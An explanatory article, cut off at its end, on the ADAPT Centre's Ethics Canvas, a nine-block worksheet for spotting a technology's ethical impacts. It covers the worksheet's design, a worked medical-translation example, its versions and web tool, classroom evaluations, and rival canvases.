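# The ADAPT Centre's Ethics Canvas and its work in applied digital ethics

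## Why was the Ethics Canvas made, and where did its design come from?

The Ethics Canvas is a one-page sheet, on paper or online, on which the team behind a new technology works out whom it may affect, how, and what to change in response. It has nine labelled blocks, each with a prompt for discussion. Researchers at ADAPT, an Irish research centre for digital content technology, developed it in the second half of the 2010s for engineers, designers, founders and other practitioners who build things and usually have no training in ethics. They took the format from a popular business tool, the Business Model Canvas, and released their version free of charge under a Creative Commons licence.

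According to ADAPT, Trinity College Dublin coordinates the centre, Dublin City University co-hosts it, and six other Irish universities are partners. Its research includes machine translation, personalisation and data governance. The Irish government funds the centre through Research Ireland, and previously did so through Science Foundation Ireland. When the canvas appeared, the European Regional Development Fund was also contributing.

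The project's website, ADAPT's *The Ethics Canvas*, lists a team of five. Wessel Reijers, then a doctoral candidate working on the ethics of technology, developed the concept, and David Lewis, a computer scientist at Trinity, coordinated the work. Killian Levacher, a researcher in language processing, and Arturo Calvo, a software architect who had founded three companies, also worked on the concept, and Calvo handled business development. Farnoosh Mohri built the web interface. Harshvardhan Pandit and Andreas Burburdan also took part in the design. The group had more experience in software and start-ups than in philosophy, which partly explains what they made. In ADAPT's *Ethics Canvas*, a short introduction to the tool, Lewis worries about designers who get carried away and forget everyone except the immediate user, and says that for technical people the exercise is "like teaching the fundamentals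 of good manners".

### What existing practice lacked

University researchers mostly encounter ethics as codes of conduct and "ethics clearance", a committee's approval of a research proposal, while companies mostly encounter it as law, particularly data protection law. *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation* (Reijers, Koidl, Lewis and colleagues, 2018), which presented the canvas to other researchers, argues that both arrangements are usually reactive, are poorly suited to anticipating what a technology will do to people, and leave little room for reflection. A team can treat every trial volunteer impeccably and still release a product that harms other people. The criticism is plausible, but the paper offers it as a general description and cites no survey of how universities or firms behave.

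They had much better documentation for a second complaint, about the methods ethicists had already devised. Reijers, Wright, Brey and colleagues (2017) had systematically reviewed those methods in *Methods for Practising Ethics in Research and Innovation*. Reijers's doctoral thesis, *Practising Narrative Virtue Ethics of Technology in Research and Innovation* (2019), describes the search in detail. The reviewers ran ten queries in each of three databases (Web of Knowledge, Scopus and SpringerLink) and got 2,626 hits, including duplicates. They kept a source only if its title and abstract showed a concern with ethics, a setting in research and innovation, and a method for bringing the two together. That left 73 distinct sources, whose reference lists supplied another 63. In these 136 sources they found 35 methods, which they sorted by the stage of a project at which each applies.

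Eight of the methods were *ex ante*, meaning they deal with emerging technologies that have no concrete design yet. Most of them try to answer the Collingridge dilemma, which is that early on nobody knows what harm a technology will do, and by the time people do know, it is hard to change. One such method is scenario writing, in which the ethicist describes the present moral landscape, imagines the technology being introduced, and works out how the resulting controversies might be settled.

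Fourteen were *intra* methods, for use while people are designing a technology. The most discussed was value sensitive design, in which investigators define the human values at stake, study how the people concerned regard them, and examine which technical features help or hinder those values. Another, ethical impact assessment, has fifteen steps, from deciding whether an assessment is necessary to arranging an outside audit.

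The remaining thirteen were *ex post* methods, for technologies already in use. Many of their users fill in checklists or an "ethical matrix", a grid with moral principles along one side and stakeholders along the other. (A stakeholder here is a type of person or a group with a moral concern in a project, whether or not they use its product.) In each cell, the assessor considers whether the technology respects or infringes that principle for that stakeholder.

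The reviewers criticised all three classes. Ex ante methods rely on speculation about the future, and their users tend to assume that with enough foresight they will eventually know how to act. An assessor using ex post methods may find that security and privacy conflict, and have no procedure for deciding between them or for choosing among alternative designs. Methods in all three classes call for stakeholders to take part but include no guidance on how to select them, and some present participants with a list of values fixed in advance.

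The criticism that mattered for the canvas was that the intra methods gave ethicists several ways to take part in a design project, but engineers almost no way to do the ethics themselves. The one partial exception was ETHICS, a workplace method for designing information systems, which had no grounding in ethical theory.

Each criticism came with recommendations. Users of foresight methods should discuss the limits of what anyone can know about the future, and where foresight fails, they should examine present promises and expectations or turn to virtue ethics. Assessors should have a reasoned way to balance conflicting principles. The choice of stakeholders should be justified, and the stakeholders should help shape the framework of the analysis. Approaches to ethical design should fit into practitioners' daily work, especially the task of identifying ethical issues. The Ethics Canvas is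 mainly a response to that last recommendation.

The review's searches covered only sources in English, and nearly all were run in October 2015. Reijers also concedes that starting from the ethics of technology probably skewed the sample away from the literature on "responsible research and innovation", a broader European discussion about aligning science with society's needs. The review would also have missed any tool that a company used in-house and never wrote up, so its finding that practitioners had little to work with applies to published methods. In the review's favour, two of the reviewers were criticising methods they had developed themselves. David Wright had developed ethical impact assessment, and Philip Brey had developed two of the other methods.

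### Why practitioners, and why a canvas

Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, also supplied the argument for putting practitioners in charge of part of the work. In a 2000 paper, he divided ethical work on technology into levels. In Reijers, Koidl and colleagues' account, people at the disclosure level explore and identify possible ethical impacts; at the theoretical level, they develop moral theory and use it to evaluate those impacts; and at the application level, they deliberate about what to do. A case in the opening of Reijers's thesis shows the difference. A banker notices that her software suggests refusing loans to one racial minority surprisingly often. Noticing this is disclosure, judging whether the pattern is unjust and by what standard requires theory, and deciding how to change the software or the bank's use of it is application.

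Brey argued that researchers and designers are indispensable at the disclosure level because they understand the technology in ways that many ethicists and policy-makers do not. An engineer, for example, knows what a system records and what a small modification could make it do.

This argument is good but limited, because knowing a system well is different from knowing the people it will affect. Critics of value sensitive design had already complained of ethicists "speaking for others", deciding on behalf of absent people who counts and what would harm them. A team of engineers filling in a sheet on its own can do the same. Reijers accepts a related limit, writing that broad participation may well produce knowledge about impacts but does not by itself produce a moral judgement.

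The canvas's developers drew two requirements from Brey's argument. People without a substantial background in ethics had to be able to use the tool, and people in different roles had to be able to use it together. The second requirement rests on the idea that a technology means different things to different people, so a programmer and a salesperson will foresee different consequences of the same feature. Each can describe what they expect as a short story about how the feature could affect a particular group, and the others can add to it or dispute it.

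Two of the reviewed methods nearly met the team's needs. ETHICS suited the workplace, and the ethical matrix was visual and easy to use. But Reijers rejected ETHICS because its basis in ethical theory was weak, and the matrix because its users cannot weigh the problems they uncover and may end up in conflict. So the team looked outside ethics, at methods for designing businesses.

The business theorists Alexander Osterwalder and Yves Pigneur published the Business Model Canvas in 2010. It is a single sheet with nine blocks, such as "key partners", "channels" and "revenue streams". A group stands around a printed copy, discusses each block and writes down ideas to describe how its organisation "creates, delivers, and captures value". Start-ups had widely adopted it, and universities across the United States used it to teach entrepreneurship. Teachers there also used it to track a young company's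 pivots, deliberate changes to a product or business model after the founders have learned something. Reijers and his colleagues wanted ethical discussion to lead to pivots too.

They could also point to a comparison by Lucassen and colleagues of three visual techniques for modelling a business. It rated the techniques on "capturing", or how accurately they represent a business, and on "communicating", or how easily outsiders can follow them. The Business Model Canvas scored best on communicating. Reijers reports no result for capturing, and a format that helps people discuss revenue streams may not help them discuss injustices. He acknowledges that the choice was partly one of convenience. He had no exhaustive overview of the alternatives, and the team already knew both applied ethics and business development.

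### Where the blocks came from

After settling on the format, the team needed nine new headings. They read philosophy of technology and the social study of science to develop these, and drew on five bodies of work.

Actor-network theory treats a technology as one element in a web of people, organisations and things that all act on one another. Its lesson for the canvas was that a product can affect people who never touch it, such as those whom social media leave out because they do not use them. (Reijers also places Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work on "relevant social groups" under this label, although it belongs to a neighbouring school, the social construction of technology.)

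Postphenomenology is the study of how technologies shape the way people perceive the world and act in it. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has shown, for example, how ultrasound changed the relationship between parents and their unborn child.

Andrew Feenberg's critical theory of technology extends the inquiry to groups, such as workers and their companies, and to the public sphere, where ideologies form and struggles break out. Constructive technology assessment adds a technology's effects on the environment and on production. Value sensitive design provided the last step, from describing impacts to making choices.

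The team tried out nine versions of the sheet among themselves and with more than 260 students. They wanted a group to be able to finish it within an hour and a half without looking anything up, so they removed academic terms that people did not understand at once.

| What the team considers | Theory | Term in the literature | Wording on the canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the technology affects | Actor-network theory | Relevant social group, actor, actant | Individuals affected; groups affected |
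| How it affects them | Postphenomenology | Human-technology-world relation | Behaviour; relations |
| | Critical theory of technology | Ideology; struggles | Worldviews; social conflicts |
| | Constructive technology assessment | Risks of products and processes; environmental aspects | Product or service failure; problematic use of resources |
| What to do about it | Value sensitive design | Technical choices driven by value considerations | What can we do? |

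Most of these substitutions lose little meaning. Replacing "ideology" with "worldviews" loses more, because in critical theory "ideology" implies a suspicion that someone's power is at work. Postphenomenologists hold that an ethical impact is a relation between people and a technology, and more than a consequence of it. Part of this idea is also lost, because a group filling in a block headed "behaviour" will naturally list consequences.

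### A tool that came before its theory

In his thesis, Reijers proposes a complete method for practising ethics in research and innovation, of which the canvas is a small part. He bases the method on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character and how people acquire it through habit. He prefers virtue ethics to theories that judge an action by its outcomes, because nobody can foresee the outcomes of a radically new technology, but people can become better at coping with surprises. He also prefers it to theories of duty, because he wants to influence everyday work and thinks general rules are too blunt for that.

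To this he adds the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea that people make sense of their lives by arranging characters and events into a plot. Reijers argues that technologies help to arrange them. His method therefore begins with gathering and interpreting narratives about a "technical practice", such as crossing a border that has automated controls. The people applying it then evaluate the practice and finally make prescriptions, which may include an ethical oath, civic education or democratic decision-making. The canvas is a tool for gathering the narratives, and the stories that a team writes into its blocks are supposed to be raw material for the interpretation that follows.

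Reijers admits that the choice of blocks in the canvas "does unfortunately not align" with his own philosophical approach, because he developed the two in parallel and the team had to finalise the canvas for its classroom evaluation before the philosophy was ready. In a footnote to a paper from the year before, however, Reijers, Koidl and colleagues state that the canvas fits a new narrative method. Both texts describe the purpose of the reading behind the blocks as "pragmatically gathering different vantage points" and disclaim any single coherent framework.

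This is defensible for a brainstorming tool, because a group trying to notice things benefits from several perspectives, whether or not they agree. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the thesis. Reijers faults other people's checklists as arbitrary, arguing that without a systematic theory nobody can justify including one item and leaving out another, and the same objection applies to the nine blocks.

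In practice, this also means that the canvas skips one of Brey's levels. The first eight blocks are for disclosure, and the ninth, "What can we do?", is for application. No block covers the level in between, where somebody would have to decide which impacts are serious and which should give way when two of them conflict.

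## How does a team fill in the canvas?

A team fills in the nine blocks in four stages. Its members list the people their product may affect, discuss how those people's lives may change, consider what the product uses up and what happens if it fails, and then decide what to do. This order is hard to see on the printed sheet because the last block, "What can we do?", is in the middle.

The developers presented version 1.9 in 2018. Except where noted, the prompts quoted here come from ADAPT's 2017 printed sheet for version 1.8, which has the same nine-block structure.

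With a limit of an hour and a half, a group has ten minutes for each block. According to *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation*, the students who tried out the canvas attended a one-hour lecture on the manual, then split into groups of three or four and spent less time than that limit, about an hour, on the web version, either in the same room or on a conference call.

*The Ethics Canvas Handbook*, by Reijers, Lewis and colleagues, explains each block with examples. The copy in ADAPT's code repository is for an older canvas with twelve blocks, so readers have to match its block names to those of the newer canvas themselves. It is also unfinished in places. The definition of "remedial action" breaks off mid-sentence, and the introduction mentions a worked case that does not appear.

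The example below is invented, but it builds on a hazard from the handbook, translation software that gets an important medical protocol wrong. A small company is developing software to translate hospital discharge instructions, the pages a patient takes home about medicines, wound care and when to come back. An engineer, a designer, a salesperson and a nurse who advises the company fill in the canvas together.

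### Individuals and groups

In "Individuals affected", the team lists types of people, such as men and women, users and non-users, or age groups. Reijers and colleagues recommend including those the product affects directly, as users or producers, those it affects indirectly, through other people's use of it, and those it puts at a disadvantage, through lack of access or discrimination. The last criterion is especially useful because a company's customer records will not contain these people.

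The translation team starts with patients who read little English, the relatives who care for them at home, and the nurses who hand over the instructions. When they consider who might be disadvantaged, they add patients who cannot read in any language and those whose language the software does not cover. The nurse adds the hospital's interpreters.

"Groups affected" is for "collectives or communities", including unions, religious and environmental groups, professional bodies, competitors and government agencies. The team also considers what interest each might have in the product. *Towards an Open Data Vocabulary for Canvas Driven Innovation Ethics* (Lewis, Pandit and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the two blocks more clearly by explaining that a group has some kind of advocate or representative who could take up an ethical issue. Interpreters therefore belong in the first block and their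 professional association in the second. The team also lists the hospital, the health regulator and a charity that supports migrants as groups.

The team could telephone groups that have representatives, which would partly address the worry about engineers speaking for absent people. But the canvas has no prompt to call anyone, and the developers designed the session so that nobody would need to.

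### Changes in people's lives

The next four blocks are about what the product does to the people on those two lists.

Under "Behaviour", the team discusses "problematic changes to individual behaviour", such as new habits, different schedules, or people becoming more individualistic or materialistic. Reijers and colleagues advise participants to imagine themselves as one of the people they have listed. In the example, the nurse says that her colleagues now go through the instructions with an interpreter and ask the patient to repeat them. They may stop doing both once they have a page that looks finished in the patient's language.

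Under "Relations", the version 1.8 sheet mistakenly has a second prompt about individual behaviour, nearly identical to the behaviour prompt in version 1.7. A team that follows it will discuss the same thing twice. The correct prompt is on ADAPT's version 1.7 sheet and covers changes in how people communicate and how often they are in contact. The handbook adds changes in authority, such as a manager who gains power over employees by seeing their personal data.

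The translation team thinks of a man whose daughter has always interpreted for him. With the software, he can read his instructions without her learning his diagnosis. The canvas has no block for benefits like this, so the team can record only what he loses, which is the chance to ask questions while she interprets. Leaving out benefits keeps a team from turning the exercise into a sales pitch, but it also means nobody can use the completed canvas to judge whether a harm is worth accepting.

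In "Worldviews", the team considers how the project could affect "the general perception of somebody's role in society". This prompt ends at a comma on the version 1.8 sheet because its examples, about individualism and materialism, have moved to "Behaviour". The handbook illustrates the block with the argument that Amazon and eBay have made people more materialistic. Such changes are hard to foresee and even harder to attribute to one product, so a team without the examples may well leave the block empty. The translation team writes that hospital staff may come to see a patient who still wants an interpreter as demanding.

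"Group conflicts" covers relationships between the groups the team has identified, "e.g. employers and unions". Reijers and colleagues mention the dispute between Uber and taxi drivers' unions, and another between police and privacy organisations over surveillance drones. Here the team foresees that the hospital will cut interpreters' hours and that their association will object. The salesperson adds that the hospital and the company may blame each other for a wrong translation.

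### Failure and resources

The next two blocks are not tied to particular stakeholders. So far the team has mostly assumed that the product works, but in "Product or service failure" they consider technical and human error, security breaches, lost data, and the company's bankruptcy or takeover.

The engineer knows that translation software sometimes leaves a word untranslated. If it leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish text, the patient may read it as the Spanish word for eleven and take eleven tablets a day. The designer worries that if the company goes bankrupt after the hospital has dismissed its interpreters, patients will have neither the software nor an interpreter.

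The prompt for "Problematic use of resources" gives impacts on climate, privacy and employment as examples. In the handbook, resources include people's leisure time and privacy, as well as energy and scarce raw materials. The team's most awkward entry is about privacy, because the company has been training its software on old discharge letters without the patients' consent. It has also been relying on bilingual nurses to correct drafts during their breaks.

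### Choosing four impacts

In "What can we do?", the team picks the four most important impacts and looks for ways to solve them. The prompt allows changes to the product or the organisation, recommendations for how to use the product, and clearer explanations to users of "the values driving the design". In the handbook, Reijers and colleagues also suggest proposing new public policies.

The translation team settles on these:

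| Impact | Change |
|---|---|
| A mistranslation leads a patient to take the wrong dose | The software takes doses and times only from phrases that a medical translator has approved; if it has no approved phrase, it prints nothing and alerts the nurse |
| Nurses stop calling interpreters | Before printing instructions for insulin, blood thinners and other high-risk medicines, the nurse has to record a conversation with an interpreter |
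| Patients who cannot read, or whose language is missing, get nothing they can use | The company adds spoken instructions in every language it covers, and the software books an interpreter for the others |
| The company uses patients' letters without their agreement | It discards the old letters, deletes new ones after printing, and pays nurses to write fictitious letters for training |

These are real changes to a product, and the team could plausibly have come up with them in ninety minutes. The weaknesses are in how it chose among the impacts. ADAPT advertises the canvas as "a robust process to ensure that ethical considerations are captured", and the team did capture the interpreters' lost work. The team then left this problem off its list, perhaps because nobody in the room was an interpreter, and did not have to give a reason. The sheet and handbook contain no scores for severity or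 likelihood, no rule for ranking impacts, and no explanation of why there should be four.

Two of the remedies also conflict. If the company deletes every letter after printing, its engineers cannot check them for mistranslations later. The canvas does not help the team choose between the two remedies.

The canvas also has no test of whether a remedy is sufficient. A remedy that relies on nurses recording their conversations with interpreters could fail, because nurses in a hurry may record conversations that never took place. Explaining the product's values is a weaker remedy still, since a team could fill in the block by promising a new paragraph on its website, which wouldn't stop the patient from getting the wrong dose.

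Lewis and colleagues write that users of the Business Model Canvas address this kind of problem by treating each entry as a hypothesis and testing it through interviews, market research and prototypes. They intended the Ethics Canvas to be revised often too, but its prompts don't include such testing. A careful team could add it. For example, the translation company could compare interpreters' own records of their calls with what the nurses entered, and return to the canvas after a month.

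### From twelve blocks to nine

ADAPT's version 1.7 of the canvas, dated 2016, had twelve blocks. The developers later removed three of them and renamed most of the rest.

| Version 1.7 | Versions 1.8 and 1.9 |
|---|---|
| Individuals affected | Individuals affected |
| Organisations and groups affected | Groups affected |
| Products and services provided | (removed) |
| Resources needed | (removed) |
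| Changes in behaviour | Behaviour |
| Changes in relations | Relations |
| Group interests | (removed) |
| Public sphere | Worldviews |
| Impact of product or service failure | Product or service failure |
| Impact of use of resources | Problematic use of resources |
| Social conflicts | Group conflicts |
| Resolving ethical impacts | What can we do? |

(In his thesis, Reijers keeps the name "social conflicts" when he lists the blocks of the newer canvas.)

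A team filling in twelve blocks in an hour and a half would have had seven and a half minutes for each, so the shorter sheet probably makes for better discussions. It also has fewer blocks that are only preparation, though a team may now skip that preparation.

Filling in "Products and services provided" made the participants agree on what they were discussing. Reijers and colleagues give the example of an imaging technology that could be used in hospitals or airport body scanners, with quite different ethical impacts. If the translation company's salesperson also hopes to sell to insurers, the engineer may not find this out from the nine-block canvas.

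Under "Resources needed" on the older sheet, teams listed what their project would use. The prompt covered energy, raw materials, labour and money, as well as trust, reputation and personal data. A team that has listed "patients' letters" is more likely to wonder where the letters came from. On the newer sheet, participants go directly to the harmful effects of resources they may never have listed.

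The loss of "Group interests" matters less, because the prompt for "Groups affected" still mentions interests. The change from social conflicts to group conflicts is easier to overlook. The older prompt covered labour disputes, ethnic conflicts and conflicts between minorities and majorities, whereas the newer one covers only relationships between groups the team has already identified. If Lewis and colleagues' definition applies, those groups have representatives. Tension between patients who get an interpreter and patients who get a printout would have fitted the old block better.

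A facilitator could restore most of this by having the team write two sentences at the top of the sheet saying what the product is, who will buy it and what it is made from. The spelling mistakes on the version 1.7 sheet ("cathegories", "failing to operated") are harmless compared with the misplaced prompt in the next version.

### The web tool

The team can also fill in the canvas on a website. ADAPT Centre's *Try the Canvas Online*, the site's home page in 2017, invites visitors to start without registering. They write ideas on cards, drag the cards between blocks and link them. For example, they can link "patients who cannot read" to the problem those patients face. On paper, the two entries sit in different blocks with nothing to show that they are related.

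An early web form from the ADAPT Centre limited each idea to a hundred characters. That suits brainstorming but leaves little room for the narratives Reijers hoped to gather.

According to Lewis and colleagues, several people can also edit a canvas together, discuss an entry in attached comments, and tag words or phrases within it. They can download the result as a PDF or as JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. If they choose to publish their canvas, the website indexes its tags and points other teams to it when they enter a similar tag. A second company working on medical translation could find the first company's entry about interpreters this way.

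The Creative Commons licence (Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0) covers the software as well as the sheet. Anyone who adapts either has to credit the source and release the new version on the same terms.

### A plan to link ethics to business

In their 2018 paper, Lewis and colleagues proposed taking this sharing much further by linking a team's Ethics Canvas and Business Model Canvas, so that people could see how decisions in one affect the other. In the example, the company's business canvas might list hospitals' savings on interpreters, while its Ethics Canvas records that interpreters will lose work. Both entries describe the same change, but someone who reads only one canvas will see either the savings or the lost work.

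They designed an open data vocabulary to make such links possible. This is an agreed set of categories, called classes, and relations that lets different programs combine their records. The main classes are "Project", which contains canvases of either type, "Canvas", which contains entries, and "BlockEntry", which is an idea in a particular block. "Tag" and "Comment" are also classes. The general "Canvas" class has subclasses for specific designs, so people can add other canvases later, including ones for privacy or the environment.

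The record of revisions uses PROV-O, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. A program can use it to record that one entry revises or quotes another, and who made the change. A company could also record which internal review led to a change. If a patient were harmed years later, investigators could check whether the team had foreseen the danger and how it responded.

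Lewis and colleagues recognised that people will not write frankly about their own product if they expect outsiders to read it, so they separated a project's internal canvases from a published version. Before publication, the team would "clean" the canvases by removing comments, trade secrets and other confidential information, rewording tags and keeping only the latest versions. A team could also share only a tag, to show that it is working on an issue without revealing what it wrote.

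This is sensible, but it largely defeats the purpose of the record for anyone outside the company. Cleaning removes the earlier versions and the comments, where a warning the company ignored would appear. Outsiders would have to rely on the company to keep the full record and hand it over.

The paper also reports a small trial with news articles. The aim was for software to tag technology news automatically and direct people filling in a canvas to relevant stories, which would be less work for them than searching academic literature. The researchers collected 102 English-language articles in January 2018 and annotated them by hand. They were able to label ethical issues, types of stakeholder, specific organisations, resources and technologies, but found ethical impacts too multifaceted to annotate.

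They then tested a standard technique that gives weight to words that are frequent in one article and rare in the rest. They thought it promising, but had too few articles to classify new ones accurately and published no accuracy figures. The failure with impacts is more informative because most of the canvas is about impacts. If trained researchers cannot label them consistently in a finished news story, tags are unlikely to reliably match one team's impacts with another's.

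Lewis and colleagues wrote that they were already extending the web tool to publish linked canvases and would release the extension as an update to the open-source code. There is no public sign that they did. In April 2025, ADAPT's main code repository still contained version 1.7. A development copy on the same server contained work on a newer version, but neither repository had changed since about 2017, before the proposal came out.

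It is unclear whether the website still works. ADAPT still linked to it in September 2026, but a link is weak evidence that a tool from 2017 still runs, saves people's work and exports it. A team planning a session should try the website beforehand and bring printed sheets. If the sheets are version 1.8, the team should correct the prompt for "Relations" by hand.

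## Does the canvas change what teams notice or build?

Students who have used the Ethics Canvas mostly say it helped them notice ethical impacts. There is hardly any evidence on whether it changes what people build, because the developers' main study ended with a questionnaire about the exercise.

### The classroom study

The study took place on an innovation course in Trinity's computer science programme, where students were developing an application and a business model for it. After the lecture on the manual, 109 of them spent about an hour in small groups applying the canvas to their own projects, and the researchers then invited everyone to fill in a questionnaire. Thirty-one students (28%) did so. They rated statements on a five-point scale, with the results that *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation* reports:

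| Statement, in summary | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise improved our understanding of the project's ethical impacts | 56% | 28% | 84% |
| It gave us a broad overview of potential impacts | 42% | 35% | 77% |
| It promoted the group's ethical behaviour | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| It widened our understanding of who is affected | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| The impacts we discussed fitted the canvas's structure | 40% | 21% | 61% |
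| It will affect our business model | 52% | 5% | 57% |
| It will affect our technology design | 32% | 16% | 48% |

Respondents agreed less as the statements moved from understanding to action. Fewer than half expected any effect on their technology, and very few felt strongly that their business model would change. These figures matter most because the canvas is meant to lead teams to pivot, but they are only respondents' predictions.

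The 84% also represents only about 26 students, or 24% of the class. The figure for the whole class could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the students who didn't answer the questionnaire would have agreed, to 95%, if all of them would have. The researchers acknowledge that the volunteers may have been the students who engaged most with the exercise.

Even the count of 26 is approximate, because some of the percentages cannot come from 31 people answering one question. For example, 56% of 31 is 17.4 people. The researchers worded some statements as negations to check that students were paying attention. The percentages would fit if the researchers had pooled the answers to two or three versions of a statement, but the paper does not explain this.

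One of their conclusions does not follow from the answers. They asked whether the students had considered impacts previously unknown or unclear to them, found that only 21% disagreed, and concluded that most had. But a five-point scale has a neutral midpoint, and if 30% chose it, fewer than half agreed. For every other statement, the paper reports the share of students who agreed. It omits that figure here, although this question comes closest to testing whether the canvas helps people notice things.

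There was no comparison group either. The researchers explain that they could not compare the canvas with a similar tool because practitioners had none in everyday use. But they could have given half the groups the same lecture and an hour to discuss ethics with a blank sheet of paper, which would have shown how much the nine blocks add. They also had around thirty completed canvases but published no count of the stakeholders and impacts each group found.

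Reijers is more cautious in his thesis, where he calls the exercise exploratory and warns readers not to treat it as an experiment that could provide conclusive evidence. He notes that a questionnaire gives no insight into long-term effects and recommends trying the canvas with professional teams. Yet he writes that the research suggests practitioners find this way of doing ethics valuable, although all the respondents were students.

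He then assesses his work against the recommendations of the 2017 review. He credits the canvas with bringing ethics into practitioners' daily work, and with letting researchers consider for themselves which impacts matter rather than leaving that to a committee. He concedes that he gives no proper guidance on selecting stakeholders and no procedure for choosing between alternative designs. He also concedes that the canvas supports only one of the nine steps in his method. The claim about daily work is premature, because the students used the canvas only once, for an assignment set by a lecturer.

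Lewis and colleagues, writing in the same year as the study, cite it for "some observed design pivots arising from the ethical assessment", which is a stronger result than the study's preprint reports. The preprint reports only intentions and states that the answers do not directly show that students had acted or would act. Reijers's later account also reports only intentions. Lewis, Reijers and Pandit worked on both papers, so they may well have seen students change their designs in class. But the quoted phrase is weak evidence until one of them describes what a group had planned and what it built instead.

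### Use and adaptation

Nearly 500 students had used the canvas by 2018, according to Lewis and colleagues. They were undergraduate to doctoral students in computer science, engineering and business. Some worked on their own projects, while others analysed emerging technologies or existing products. Teachers evidently found the canvas practical enough to keep assigning it, but its use in teaching is not evidence of its use in companies. Cahill (2019), in *The Specification of a 'Human Factors and Ethics' Canvas for Socio-technical Systems*, found little information about how industry was using this or other ethics canvases.

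The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, based its Data Ethics Canvas on the Ethics Canvas. The 2019 version has fifteen blocks, several of them about where a project's data comes from, what rights and limitations come with it, and who else will receive it. Other blocks cover things the original lacks, including positive effects, who is responsible for each action, and when the team will review its answers. However, a single block for all negative effects on people replaces the original's separate prompts about behaviour, relations, worldviews and group conflicts. The OECD lists the Data Ethics Canvas in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it does not vet the tools it lists, and nobody has submitted a use case for this one.

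Cahill, who studies human factors (how people interact with the systems they use) in Trinity's School of Psychology, departed further from the original. Cahill's complaint was that ethics canvases made little use of the field's methods for collecting evidence from stakeholders. A team using the Human Factors and Ethics Canvas therefore records what it has learned from interviews, observation and design sessions. The team first examines how it has framed the problem, then considers stakeholders' needs, and can then add "deep dives" into topics such as data ethics and implementation.

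Cahill developed this canvas in projects on driving assistance for older adults, assisted living and patient monitoring. It is much better than the Ethics Canvas at addressing the worry about engineers speaking for absent people, but it takes far more work than a ninety-minute discussion. Cahill's paper does not evaluate whether the extra work is worthwhile.

### Objections from the makers of rival canvases

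The most detailed outside criticism comes from a group of mainly Swiss researchers who have designed two rivals to the canvas. In *Digital Ethics Canvas* (2023), Hardebolle, Macko and colleagues praise the Ethics Canvas for focusing on the risks a product creates for others, since most business canvases cover only risks to the project itself, and for being general enough for teams in any field to use. But they worry that novice engineers may overlook concerns that nobody prompts them to consider, such as sustainability.

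Fairness would have been a better example than sustainability, because the prompt for "Problematic use of resources" mentions climate impacts. The handbook mentions discrimination but the sheet does not, so a team could fill in all nine blocks without considering whether its software works worse for some groups than for others. The canvas's developers had already accepted part of this criticism when they concluded, after their classroom study, that the structure needed to accommodate more kinds of impact.

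The rival Digital Ethics Canvas has six "lenses": beneficence, non-maleficence, privacy, fairness, sustainability and empowerment. Teams write the product's expected benefits under beneficence. Under the other five, they answer printed questions and write down risks and ways to reduce them.

Hardebolle and colleagues tried the canvas with 26 master's students in a three-hour class and with 16 experts in a ninety-minute workshop. On a scale from 1 (useless) to 7 (useful), the students gave it an average of 5.84 and the experts 6.50. These ratings again measure perceived usefulness. The students also averaged 74% on an exam question the following week, but there was no comparison group to show what they would have scored without the canvas.

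In *Ethics-by-Design Canvas*, Berney, Hardebolle and colleagues (2025) criticise the Ethics Canvas for lacking an ethical framework, not being specific to digital technology, and directing users to general negative impacts instead of particular ethical issues. All five people who wrote the 2023 paper, which praised the canvas's generality, also worked on this one, so they had come to see that generality as a shortcoming. Whether it is one depends on the project. A software team will probably get more from questions about bias and personal data, but a team developing a new material would have little use for them.

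The objection about theory is fair, since the Ethics Canvas's developers chose not to build on a single theory, but it also applies to the Ethics-by-Design Canvas. Berney and colleagues selected its five lenses (welfare, fairness, autonomy, privacy and sustainability) with the help of a literature review that listed twelve concerns. They connect the lenses with different parts of moral philosophy, such as welfare with utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and autonomy with theories of duty. But they give teams no way to decide when two lenses conflict, and leave that problem to future work. They also concede that fixed lenses can encourage a "checklist mentality", although they include a blank sixth lens for other concerns.

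Their canvas is better at helping a team set priorities because it has symbols for how likely a risk is, how much harm it would do and how well a remedy would work.

### Measuring "ethical blindness"

Berney and colleagues also ran a more ambitious study than the one in Dublin, with 26 master's students in Neuchâtel who spent ten weeks designing digital products in groups. They learned about the canvas in a four-hour class before the project started, and in week 4 they applied it to their own prototypes in a two-hour workshop.

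The aim was to reduce "ethical blindness", a temporary inability to see that a decision has an ethical side. To measure this, the researchers had each student draw a concept map, a diagram of linked ideas, at the start and again in week 10. The maps answered the question "What are the ethical risks associated with Information Systems?" One researcher scored them out of eight, with up to six points for the range of risks and the relevance of the examples, and up to two for the clarity of the diagram. Another researcher checked the scores.

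The average score rose from 2.53 to 4.38. (The first figure is from the paper's table; its text has 2.35.) At the start, 20 students mentioned privacy, eight mentioned autonomy and hardly any mentioned risks under the other lenses. By the end, at least nine students mentioned risks under each of the five lenses.

The maps test students' knowledge of ethical risks better than their tendency to overlook them. A student who can list five kinds of risk when a researcher asks may still miss one in an ordinary design meeting, where nobody asks. Maps also score higher for covering a range of risk types, which is what students learn to do from the lenses. The researchers acknowledge that without a control group, they cannot separate the effect of the canvas from that of the rest of the course.

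Unlike the Dublin study, this one reports specific design changes. In the discussion after the workshop, one student said their group had decided not to connect users with one another because of the risk to privacy. Another group had made its app available on desktop computers to make it fairer. These are the students' own accounts, but they are precise enough to check against the prototypes.

The workshop also showed the limits of prompting. The groups identified 61 risks, of which 18 concerned privacy and only six concerned sustainability, even though both topics had a lens and a list of questions.

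Berney and colleagues suggest that their canvas improves on the 2023 version, but the ratings give little support for this. In each study, 26 students rated the canvas on nearly the same ten pairs of adjectives. The newer canvas scored lower on eight pairs, including usefulness and simplicity, and higher only on beauty. The students came from different classes, so the newer canvas may not be worse. None of the three studies compared one canvas with another, or with no canvas.

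### What happens after the workshop

A team that notices a problem still has to act on it inside an organisation. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong and colleagues, 2022) analysed how 27 AI ethics toolkits present this work. Neither the Ethics Canvas nor the Data Ethics Canvas was among them. The most closely related toolkit was the Ethics Kit, a set of exercises and worksheets that the Open Data Institute helped make.

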